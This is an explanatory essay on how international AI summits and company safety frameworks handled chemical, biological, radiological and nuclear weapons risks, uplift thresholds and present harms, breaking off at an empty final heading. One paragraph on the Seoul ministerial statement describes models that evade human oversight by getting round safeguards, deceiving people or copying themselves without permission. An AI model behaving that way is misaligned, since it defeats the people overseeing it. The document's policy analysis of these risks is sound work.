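# How international AI summits and the International AI Safety Report framed CBRN and other risks

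## Which risks did the Bletchley Declaration single out, and why?

Since November 2023 governments have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). They have also backed a scientific report on the risks of the technology, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Each summit statement and each edition of the report puts a long list of worries into some order: cyberattacks, disinformation, biased decisions, lost jobs, machines that escape human control, and weapons that can kill on a large scale. The main events so far are these:

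- **November 2023:** AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, United Kingdom, where governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration.
- **May 2024:** interim edition of the scientific report, followed by the AI Seoul Summit.
- **January 2025:** first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*.
- **February 2025:** AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **February 2026:** second full edition of the report, followed by the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

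Officials call these weapons CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Chemical weapons poison people, biological weapons spread disease or toxins, radiological weapons scatter radioactive material, and nuclear weapons release energy from the atomic nucleus. Security specialists group these weapons and their materials together because each type of weapon can cause mass casualties. In 2023, the worry about AI was mostly that a chatbot might guide someone without training through work that used to require a specialist's knowledge.

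Frontier AI is the summits' term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The British government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* explained that in autumn 2023 this chiefly meant the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. That July, four AI companies had launched an industry body with a narrower definition, limited to models that exceed existing ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that "frontier model" was a moving target and left existing models out of regulation. The British wording, "match or exceed", partly addresses this objection because it includes the best models already on sale, but the standard still changes as models improve.

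### What the governments agreed

The UK published the agreed text, which has no legal force, on 1 November 2023 as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it along with the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration's first two paragraphs are mostly about AI's promise. The governments affirm that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" and note that people already encounter it in housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice. In the third paragraph, they turn to the dangers in those same areas. They list ten matters that need attention, including human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, and privacy and data protection, and also raise concerns about manipulated or deceptive content. They call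 all of these issues "critically important" and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

The fourth paragraph deals only with frontier AI. The governments attribute "substantial risks" to deliberate misuse of the models and to models that depart from what humans intend. They are "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and also where frontier AI "may amplify" existing problems such as disinformation. They see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

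The declaration refers to "biotechnology" rather than "biological weapons", and the words "weapon", "chemical", "radiological" and "nuclear" appear nowhere in it. It therefore covers only the biological part of CBRN explicitly enough to recognise, and only by implication. A reader who knew nothing of the preparations could take the phrase to cover a laboratory accident as easily as an attack. The words "such as" leave the list of domains open to others. The same paragraph of the declaration also defines frontier AI more broadly than usual, including "relevant specific narrow AI", meaning systems built for one kind of task, where these could cause harm. Software that designs proteins is an obvious candidate, though the governments gave no example.

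Later in the text, the governments promise to cooperate on the broad range of AI risks through existing international forums. For frontier risks, they "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation, both in those forums and at further AI safety summits. They plan to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop national policies that address them, including safety testing and more openness from developers. They also promise to support a network of research on frontier AI safety, and the later scientific report builds on that commitment.

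The UK government's press release ranked the risks differently from the declaration. *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) described frontier AI as the systems "where we face the most urgent and dangerous risks", a superlative that is not in the declaration. It gave disinformation the same prominence as cybersecurity and biotechnology. It said countries had "also noted" bias and privacy, which is much weaker than the declaration's "critically important". In the trade press, ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* followed the release, listing disinformation as the third of three key areas of risk. Rashik Parmar, chief executive of BCS, the British professional body for computing, told ITPro that he was pleased to see disinformation included and thought it "more pressing than speculation about existential risk".

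### Where the emphasis came from

The UK government, as host, had chosen most of these risks before the summit began. When it announced its objectives on 4 September 2023, its only example of a dangerous capability was the spread of information "which could undermine biosecurity". Its introductory guidance, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), then narrowed the agenda to two categories. These were misuse, such as AI helping a bad actor with "biological or cyber-attacks", and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to share their values and intentions. The declaration's fourth paragraph repeated both categories, along with the biology and cyber examples, almost unchanged.

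The discussion paper that the government released a week before the summit was more cautious than the agenda. It grouped risks under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Biological and chemical weapons came under misuse, in a passage on "dual use" science, which can serve medicine or an attack. The paper reported that models could give tailored laboratory instructions and had some ability to troubleshoot experiments, but that experts disagreed about the size of the danger. It described the impact of current systems as "still limited" because novel laboratory work remained difficult, though it predicted that near-future models would lower some of the barriers. It also acknowledged that studies did not yet control for what people could find with existing tools such as web search, so nobody could tell how much the AI had added.

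The companion paper *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* drew on intelligence assessments. In it, British analysts judged digital risks, such as cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, to be the most likely and to have the highest impact up to 2025. The last of the six significant risks they listed is "weapon instruction", under which they named chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They added that an attacker would still need components, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. They thought these obstacles had been shrinking and that AI could speed up the process.

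Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, began his list of dangers in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) by warning that AI "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons". He then listed terrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child abuse, and finished with loss of control, which he assigned to "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and said people did not need to lose sleep over. The analysts were looking only about eighteen months ahead, which favours threats already in circulation, whereas Sunak set himself no such limit. He said he wanted Bletchley to produce a first international statement about the nature of these risks.

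The meeting followed the same plan. On 1 November delegates split into eight roundtables. Four covered the risks of misuse, sudden leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The UK published the conclusions that day in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The misuse group, chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, concluded that models of the GPT-4 class made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The loss of control group, chaired by Josephine Teo of Singapore, found that current models posed no existential risk, but that the evidence could not rule one out for future models. These discussions can't have had much influence on the declaration,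 since the government announced the agreement while they were still going on. But they show that delegates discussed weapons openly on the day their governments agreed to a declaration that used the word "biotechnology" instead.

The signatories gave no reason for choosing the softer word "biotechnology." In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued that agreement on biosecurity should come easily because every country at Bletchley belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. That was true of every country there except Israel, which has never joined. Cybersecurity was more sensitive because many in Washington saw China as the main threat and China was attending, so the discussion kept to non-state actors. Discussing terrorists with pathogens did not require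 accusing any government at the summit. The signatories may have chosen "biotechnology" to make agreement easier still, but that is a guess.

The omission of nuclear weapons is less surprising, because the preparations hardly covered them either. Sunak mentioned nuclear war only when quoting a statement by AI experts that compared the risk of extinction from AI to it. The annex excluded military uses of AI from its scope and covered radiological weapons but not nuclear ones.

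### The quarrel over present harms

Two days before it opened, more than a hundred organisations, experts and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity. The campaign group Connected by Data announced the letter on 30 October in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), and the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, printed it in full. The signatories called the summit a closed-door event at which the companies that build frontier systems were helping to shape the rules. They also said the agenda was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of those systems, and pointed instead to people who had been fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan, and to people living under biometric surveillance and predictive policing. Damini Satija made the same case in Amnesty International's *Artificial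 intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), warning against "speculative discourses".

The letter's best argument is that dealing with today's harms "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is plausible for institutions, since a regulator that cannot control hiring software is badly placed to handle anything worse. It is less persuasive for weapons, where the useful measures, such as testing what information a model can provide about pathogens, have little in common with rules on hiring. The letter does not mention weapons. Its criticism is aimed at existential risk, whereas an attack with a pathogen could kill a great many people without threatening the species or requiring a superintelligent machine.

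Kamala Harris, then US vice president, accepted the frontier risks that the letter's signatories doubted, but proposed that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, delivered at the American embassy in London on 1 November, Harris (2023) spoke of "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions", which is blunter than anything in the declaration, and said that such threats demanded global action. She then asked whether AI's harms were not also existential for an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition.

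The organisers had already addressed this objection in their introductory guidance, which described bias, misinformation and mass automation as serious but "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country at home. The guidance pointed to work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. The summit programme, also headed *AI Safety Summit* (2023), went online on 16 October, two weeks before the letter, and already included a roundtable on election disruption, bias, crime and inequality. The roundtable's chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, reported risks amounting to "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". In the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK recorded that participants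 disagreed about which risks should come first but saw no conflict between work on frontier AI and work on existing harms.

The Bletchley Declaration discusses present harms before the risks of frontier AI and calls them urgent, so its wording does not support the charge that it left them out to focus on catastrophe. Its commitments, however, favour frontier AI. The governments "welcome" other people's work on everyday harms, while their own agenda and research network are for frontier AI. The declaration also omits the letter's specific complaints. It mentions employment and justice as areas where AI is used, but does not mention dismissal by algorithm, predictive policing or the power of large technology firms.

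The organisers' reply is also flawed, because some governments at Bletchley had no seat in most of the "existing processes". By Frank's count in the CSIS commentary, nine of the countries there, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, were not represented in the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. Of the nine, only Ukraine belonged to the Council of Europe. Most of the civil society groups that had come to London for the summit were in a similar position, and met separately at the British Library.

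The governments emphasised biotechnology but set no tests, limits or duties for it. No summit text named chemical and biological weapons until Seoul, six months later.

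## How did Seoul turn weapons risks into a question of thresholds?

Six months after governments at Bletchley wrote of "biotechnology", ministers in Seoul wrote of "chemical or biological weapons". They tied the phrase to the question of how much help a model can give with such a weapon before someone has to step in. The summit called this point a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a developer or government is supposed to require safeguards or stop.

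### Three texts and their signatories

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The declaration mentions a "broad range of risks from AI" but names no weapon. Most of it is about compatible rules, human rights, digital divides and cooperation between AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models.

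The same day, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments. The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the signatories, along with France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu. The number later grew to twenty, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The companies promised to manage "severe risks", but the commitments don't name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mention cybersecurity only as a way to protect the companies' own unreleased models.

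On 22 May a larger group of ministers, representing 27 countries and the EU, agreed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The countries included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. The statement is the only one of the three texts that mentions weapons.

China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, is missing from the ministers' list. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but was not part of the agreements. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, put this more gently, saying that China "participated in-person" and joined the day's discussions on safety. Neither account explains why China was not part of the agreements. The weapons passage is an unlikely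 reason, since China belongs to both of the treaties that the ministers cited.

### What the ministers counted as severe

The ministers began by calling it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", almost the phrase Kamala Harris had used in London the previous November, and they listed principles such as transparency, privacy and accountability. But they promised to look for thresholds only for "severe" risks, and they gave two examples of these.

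The ministers' first example of a severe risk is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, "as well as their means of delivery". They affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which ban these weapons, and with United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540. That resolution, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The ministers' wording follows it closely, including the phrase "means of delivery", but leaves out nuclear weapons, which the resolution also covers. They qualified that affirmation with "in accordance with each state's obligations", which accommodates Israel, a signatory at Seoul that is a party to neither convention.

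The next paragraph of the Ministerial Statement covers models that evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. Here the ministers wrote of a model's "capability or propensity", whereas for weapons they wrote only of capability. The difference makes sense because a poisoner supplies the intention and needs only knowledge from the model, while a model that escapes supervision must have both the ability and the tendency to do so. The ministers cited no treaty on oversight, and no such treaty exists. They asked instead for more empirical data on highly autonomous systems.

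The ministers' text has large omissions. It does not mention radiological weapons, and it covers nuclear weapons only through the contents of the resolution. It is limited to non-state actors, so it does not cover a government using AI in its own weapons programme, as one might expect from a text that several nuclear-armed states had to sign. It is more surprising that the ministers gave no cyber example of a severe risk, since Bletchley had put cybersecurity beside biotechnology and British analysts had judged digital threats the most likely ones up to 2025. The ministers explained none of these choices, but they wrote that severe risks "could be posed" in the ways they described, which leaves the list open to additions.

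The ministers wanted to find the point at which risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". This wording suggests that a tester would first assess how much the model could help an attacker with its safeguards off. If it could help too much, the developer would need safeguards strong enough to bring the risk back down. A model could therefore cross a threshold and still go on sale. The ministers did not say how much assistance counts as "meaningful", and companies have struggled with that word since.

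### What the companies promised to do

Under the commitments, a company assesses its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduces them, and monitors how close each model comes to those thresholds. It describes the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds and the steps it will take if the safeguards fail. In extreme cases, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. It publishes all of this in a safety framework, which the signatories promised to have ready for the Paris summit in February 2025.

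So each company chooses its own limits and tests. The signatories agreed that thresholds should have input from "trusted actors", including home governments where appropriate, and that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached them. Thresholds should also align with international agreements that the home government has joined. For most signatories, those would include the two weapons conventions, so the commitments include weapons risks by implication, although the companies never named them.

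According to *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had set even high-level thresholds at the time. The post described the commitments as about the best one could hope for short of a specific shared policy, but expressed doubt that anyone would check the results: "if a company makes a basically meaningless" framework, "people might not notice".

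### No agreed thresholds in Paris

Governments had set themselves the same deadline, in weaker terms. They planned to identify thresholds together with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the Paris summit. The UK government's press release described the plan more firmly, as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and quoted Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, as saying that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Within a day or so, Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* went further, reporting that the countries would be "collectively agreeing" on the limits.

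Governments brought no agreed thresholds to Paris. On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held an official side event. Its first panel was titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?", according to the programme in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025). The same page accurately calls the Seoul pledge an "ambition". The OECD's account of the discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, notes that the various kinds of threshold still had no universally accepted definitions.

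Thresholds were hard to set partly for technical reasons. American aviation regulators can require that a catastrophic failure happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours because they have long records of flights and failures. Participants at the side event pointed out that nobody has comparable data for frontier models, because the models are new, keep changing and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when engineers began to set limits for it. That reply is fair, and it suggests that governments could have started with rough thresholds and refined them.

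Commentators blamed the hosts. Transformer's opinion piece *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* said that Paris ignored the Seoul promises "entirely". That overstates it, given the side event, but *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also complained that the summit programme excluded any follow-up with the companies on their frameworks. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published in August 2025, drew on 166 experts and a public consultation but still warned that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

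### The first safeguards

The companies did more than the governments. In the second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most covered similar dangers, although no Seoul text had specified which ones to include. Participants at the OECD event observed that developers often set thresholds for CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy. These categories include cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which the ministers had left out.

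In 2025 three of the companies acted on those thresholds. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent over biological and chemical risks. In August Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after its tests triggered an early warning for CBRN risk. Such protections include filters that block weapons-related answers, monitoring for suspicious use, and tighter security against theft of the model.

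The three companies acted because they could no longer show that their models were safely below the threshold, not because they had shown that the models were above it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. It is a cautious approach, and probably the only workable one when the tests are so imprecise. It also means that the decision rested on each company's judgement of its own uncertainty.

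### How precisely companies define the limit

The most detailed audit of the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI. They graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 54%.

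Weapons thresholds are as vague as the rest. Most companies use terms such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. Uplift is how much better people perform with AI than with a baseline such as internet access alone. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their thresholds. OpenAI and xAI are partial exceptions. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and xAI sets its misuse threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company states what probability of such an event it would accept, so a reader cannot tell how likely the disaster would be at the threshold. Stelling and colleagues also list six signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral AI, Zhipu and Inflection AI.

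The benchmark behind these percentages is deliberately stricter than current industry practice, and it grades documents, so a careful company with a thin document scores badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that was graded. "Meaningful uplift" is still undefined despite these caveats.

A much more exact definition came from Amazon in July 2026. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, specify who the attacker is, what the attack must achieve and how large the gain must be. Outside the nuclear field, the attacker has taken at least one relevant college course but has not finished a degree in the subject. The weapon must be capable of causing at least 100 casualties. Experts then score attack plans written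 with and without the model, and uplift is "material" if a score passes two tests:

- **Statistical:** the difference is significant at the 5% level, after a correction for making many comparisons.
- **Practical:** the difference is at least 10% of the scale, so ten percentage points on an estimate of the chance of success.

Both must hold for plans that people write from scratch with the model and for plans that they improve with it.

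Amazon's researchers and outside specialists tried this on an unreleased model with 527 participants. Experts judged the participants' plans without knowing which ones the model had shaped. In all four CBRN fields, experts often rated the model's instruction as equal to their own, in 19% of biological plans and 69% of chemical ones. Yet the model gave material uplift in only one field, radiological weapons, which the ministers at Seoul had not mentioned. It would therefore have crossed a threshold based on the quality of its answers in all four fields, but it crossed the threshold based on what people achieve with those answers in only one. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and the model stayed below the thresholds when retested.

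Even here, much depends on judgement. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are expert guesses about feasibility, and the nuclear scenario concerned smuggling material rather than building a bomb. Other companies also set their thresholds differently. In the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, OpenAI refers to "novice actors" and Anthropic to people with an undergraduate background. Meta counts existing AI among the tools an attacker already has, so each new model on the market raises its baseline. Amazon and Google DeepMind cover all four kinds of weapon, but Stelling and colleagues record that Cohere expressly excludes radiological and nuclear risks because it finds the research on them immature.

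### The objection to self-set limits

The main complaint about the Seoul approach stems from this variety. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* argued before the Paris summit that limits in other dangerous industries are international and reach companies through national regulation or treaties. Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, responded to the company commitments in Computer Weekly by calling international agreement on red lines "vital".

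The companies' record partly supports the complaint. xAI set specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattacks. Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the right to judge their safeguards partly against what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little risk if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one without protection. That may be true of any single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

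The defence of letting companies set their own limits is that nobody else had any to offer. Companies can test models before release and revise a threshold in weeks, while 27 governments could not produce a proposal in nine months. The commitments also set a deadline for signatories without thresholds to publish them, and gave outsiders a text to criticise.

Lawmakers have since built on the frameworks without replacing them. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires signatories to submit a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Developers still choose the wording, and a violation is harder to prove when the threshold is "meaningful uplift" than when it is ten percentage points.

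## What happened to weapons risks at the Paris and New Delhi summits?

At the end of the AI Action Summit in Paris, on 11 February 2025, governments issued a statement that no longer mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They left weapons out again in New Delhi a year later. Weapons reappeared only in November 2026, in a separate declaration that a smaller group of governments and companies signed in Paris.

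### What the Paris statement covers

France and India chaired the summit together. In the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories set six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without market concentration
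- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability "for people and the planet"
- better coordination of international governance

They backed these with a few projects. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform for public-interest AI. The projects also included a network of observatories on AI's effect on jobs, and an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency.

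The Paris statement contains almost none of the earlier summits' vocabulary. The signatories never mention frontier AI, severe risks, thresholds, biotechnology or cyberattacks. They use the word "risks" once, when they promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", such as disinformation. Bletchley had treated disinformation as an existing problem that frontier AI might amplify, but it is the only danger the Paris signatories call a risk. They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but they do not mention the governments' own plan to propose thresholds by the Paris summit.

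According to a footnote, the statement covers "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with earlier summits. This explains why it does not mention autonomous weapons or governments' own arms programmes, but it does not explain the other omissions. A terrorist who asks a commercial chatbot for help with a nerve agent is not a military user, and the ministers at Seoul had written about that case. The footnote also seems inconsistent with the signatories' call for respect for humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

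### How many countries signed

Reports give the number of signatories as 58, 60 or 61. The Élysée's list numbers 58 states but includes Estonia twice, so it contains 57. A copy of the statement from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, making 58 countries. It reaches 60 by also counting the European Union and the African Union Commission. Cambodia probably signed late, since Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that the Élysée had told reporters more countries might join.

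The figure of 61, which Laura Caroli gives for "countries and regional blocs" in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, is harder to trace. It may come from the Élysée's numbered list, in which the European Commission is item 61, after UNESCO and the United Nations. That list continues to 73 and includes the OECD, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. The best count is 58 countries and two regional bodies. The 58 include China but not the United States or the United Kingdom.

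### Two refusals

On the day, a spokesman for the British prime minister denied that the UK was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. The government said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Ministers repeated this explanation for months in almost the same words, including Lord Vallance in a parliamentary answer of 26 February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Twycross (2025) in a letter to another peer in July.

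Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, said in an answer of 7 March, also on Parallel Parliament, that British negotiators had worked for wording that balanced opportunity with security but had failed to get agreement on all parts of the text. None of these ministers identified the "harder questions" or the governments that resisted them. The phrase could equally well refer to weapons, cyberattacks or espionage by other states. Sustainability was probably not the obstacle, because Britain signed a separate agreement on it at the same summit, as Twycross pointed out.

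The American refusal had little to do with missing security language. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and he warned against excessive regulation. He also said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

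Vance did raise security, but he focused on hostile governments. According to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused foreign adversaries of having "weaponized AI software to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", and some authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armed forces. Caroli reports that the Americans also disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A paragraph on biological weapons might therefore have won over the UK, but it would not have addressed most of the US objections.

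### The British institute's new name

On 14 February, three days after the summit, technology secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and enable crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

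Kyle gave the same examples in the same order, starting with weapons, in a written statement to the UK Parliament and a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. None of his lists included radiological or nuclear weapons. The press release also omitted loss of control, which had been half of Britain's agenda for Bletchley.

It is uncertain how much the institute changed. The press release called it "recast" but quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that it had focused on security from the start. In his written statement, Kyle added that his department dealt with bias through a separate programme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The British organisers had taken a similar position before the Bletchley summit, when they referred questions of bias to other forums.

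Caroli rightly treats the renaming as one more sign that the word "safety" was vanishing from official language. But in the same week that 58 countries left weapons out of a joint statement, the British government named them as the first reason for its institute's existence. It gave less priority than before to bias and, at least on paper, to loss of control.

### Retreat or correction?

Many safety specialists saw Paris as a retreat. "Discussions of risk were not so much deprioritised as excised," according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Participants gave presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the organisers moved discussion of the new International AI Safety Report to a back room. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, was "omnipresent" at side events, Caroli writes, while companies with new safety frameworks used the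 main stage to show off products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the summit's declaration. Its president, Max Tegmark, complained that the text "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" of Bletchley, as quoted in Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*.

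The case for this reading is based on timing. Models had become much more capable since Bletchley, and the governments had reached their own target date for proposing thresholds. They could have recorded that the work was unfinished and set a new date, but they dropped the matter without comment.

Others could see Paris as a correction. Bletchley had admitted about a hundred people from some thirty countries, by Caroli's account, whereas Paris drew more than a thousand participants from over a hundred countries. A government with no frontier developer and few data centres has good reason to worry more about being shut out of the technology, or about its effect on jobs, than about terrorists using chatbots. According to Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit*, more than a hundred civil society groups had pressed the summit on AI's harm to people and the environment.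 The Paris statement also addressed market concentration, which the Bletchley Declaration did not mention.

Preparations for the summit had also covered safety. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* described a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations that met for seven months. Its "broad lens" included safety frameworks, technical standards and ethics guidelines.

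The argument for correction explains the new subjects better than the missing ones, since governments could have covered both. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria all signed in Paris. Nine months earlier, they had all signed the Seoul ministers' text, which included a passage on chemical and biological weapons and also dealt with inclusion. They had not shown at Seoul that they found weapons a distraction from their own concerns.

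Present harms also received little attention in Paris. The signatories at Bletchley had called bias and privacy "critically important", but neither word is in the Paris statement. RUSI likewise found the discussion of current harms "notably muted". The new subjects were mostly benefits to share and investments to attract, so the change on weapons is more accurately called a retreat than an exchange of one subject for another. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

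### New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first of the series in the Global South. India "widened the lens" from frontier risks to AI's role in development, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The declaration had seven "chakras", or pillars: human capital, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth.

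*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published in full on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, omits more than the Paris statement. It does not use the words "risk", "harm" or "safety", and it does not mention weapons, frontier AI, bias, human rights or information integrity, a concern the Paris statement had kept. It comes closest to these subjects under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where the governments write that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognise the importance of "security in AI systems", which usually refers to protecting the systems from attackers, and of "industry-led voluntary measures", one of ten uses of the word "voluntary" in the declaration.

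Companies' commitments moved in the same direction. The frontier AI commitments made at Seoul were about severe risks. The first of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments is about gathering evidence on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

Far more governments signed the New Delhi Declaration than signed in Paris. By 21 February, 88 countries and organisations had joined, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala later brought the total to 91, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The signatories are 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

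It is easy to see why the United States signed the New Delhi text. In Paris, US officials reportedly disliked the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI", among other wording, and the New Delhi text uses neither adjective. The governments also promised to respect national sovereignty and took on no binding duties.

The British signature is harder to explain, because the UK had refused the Paris statement for doing too little on national security, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention national security at all. Perhaps that complaint was only part of the reason for the refusal in 2025, or perhaps the UK no longer expected summit declarations to address national security. Either way, the Paris refusal is weaker evidence of a British stand on weapons than it seemed at the time.

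### The Paris Call of November 2026

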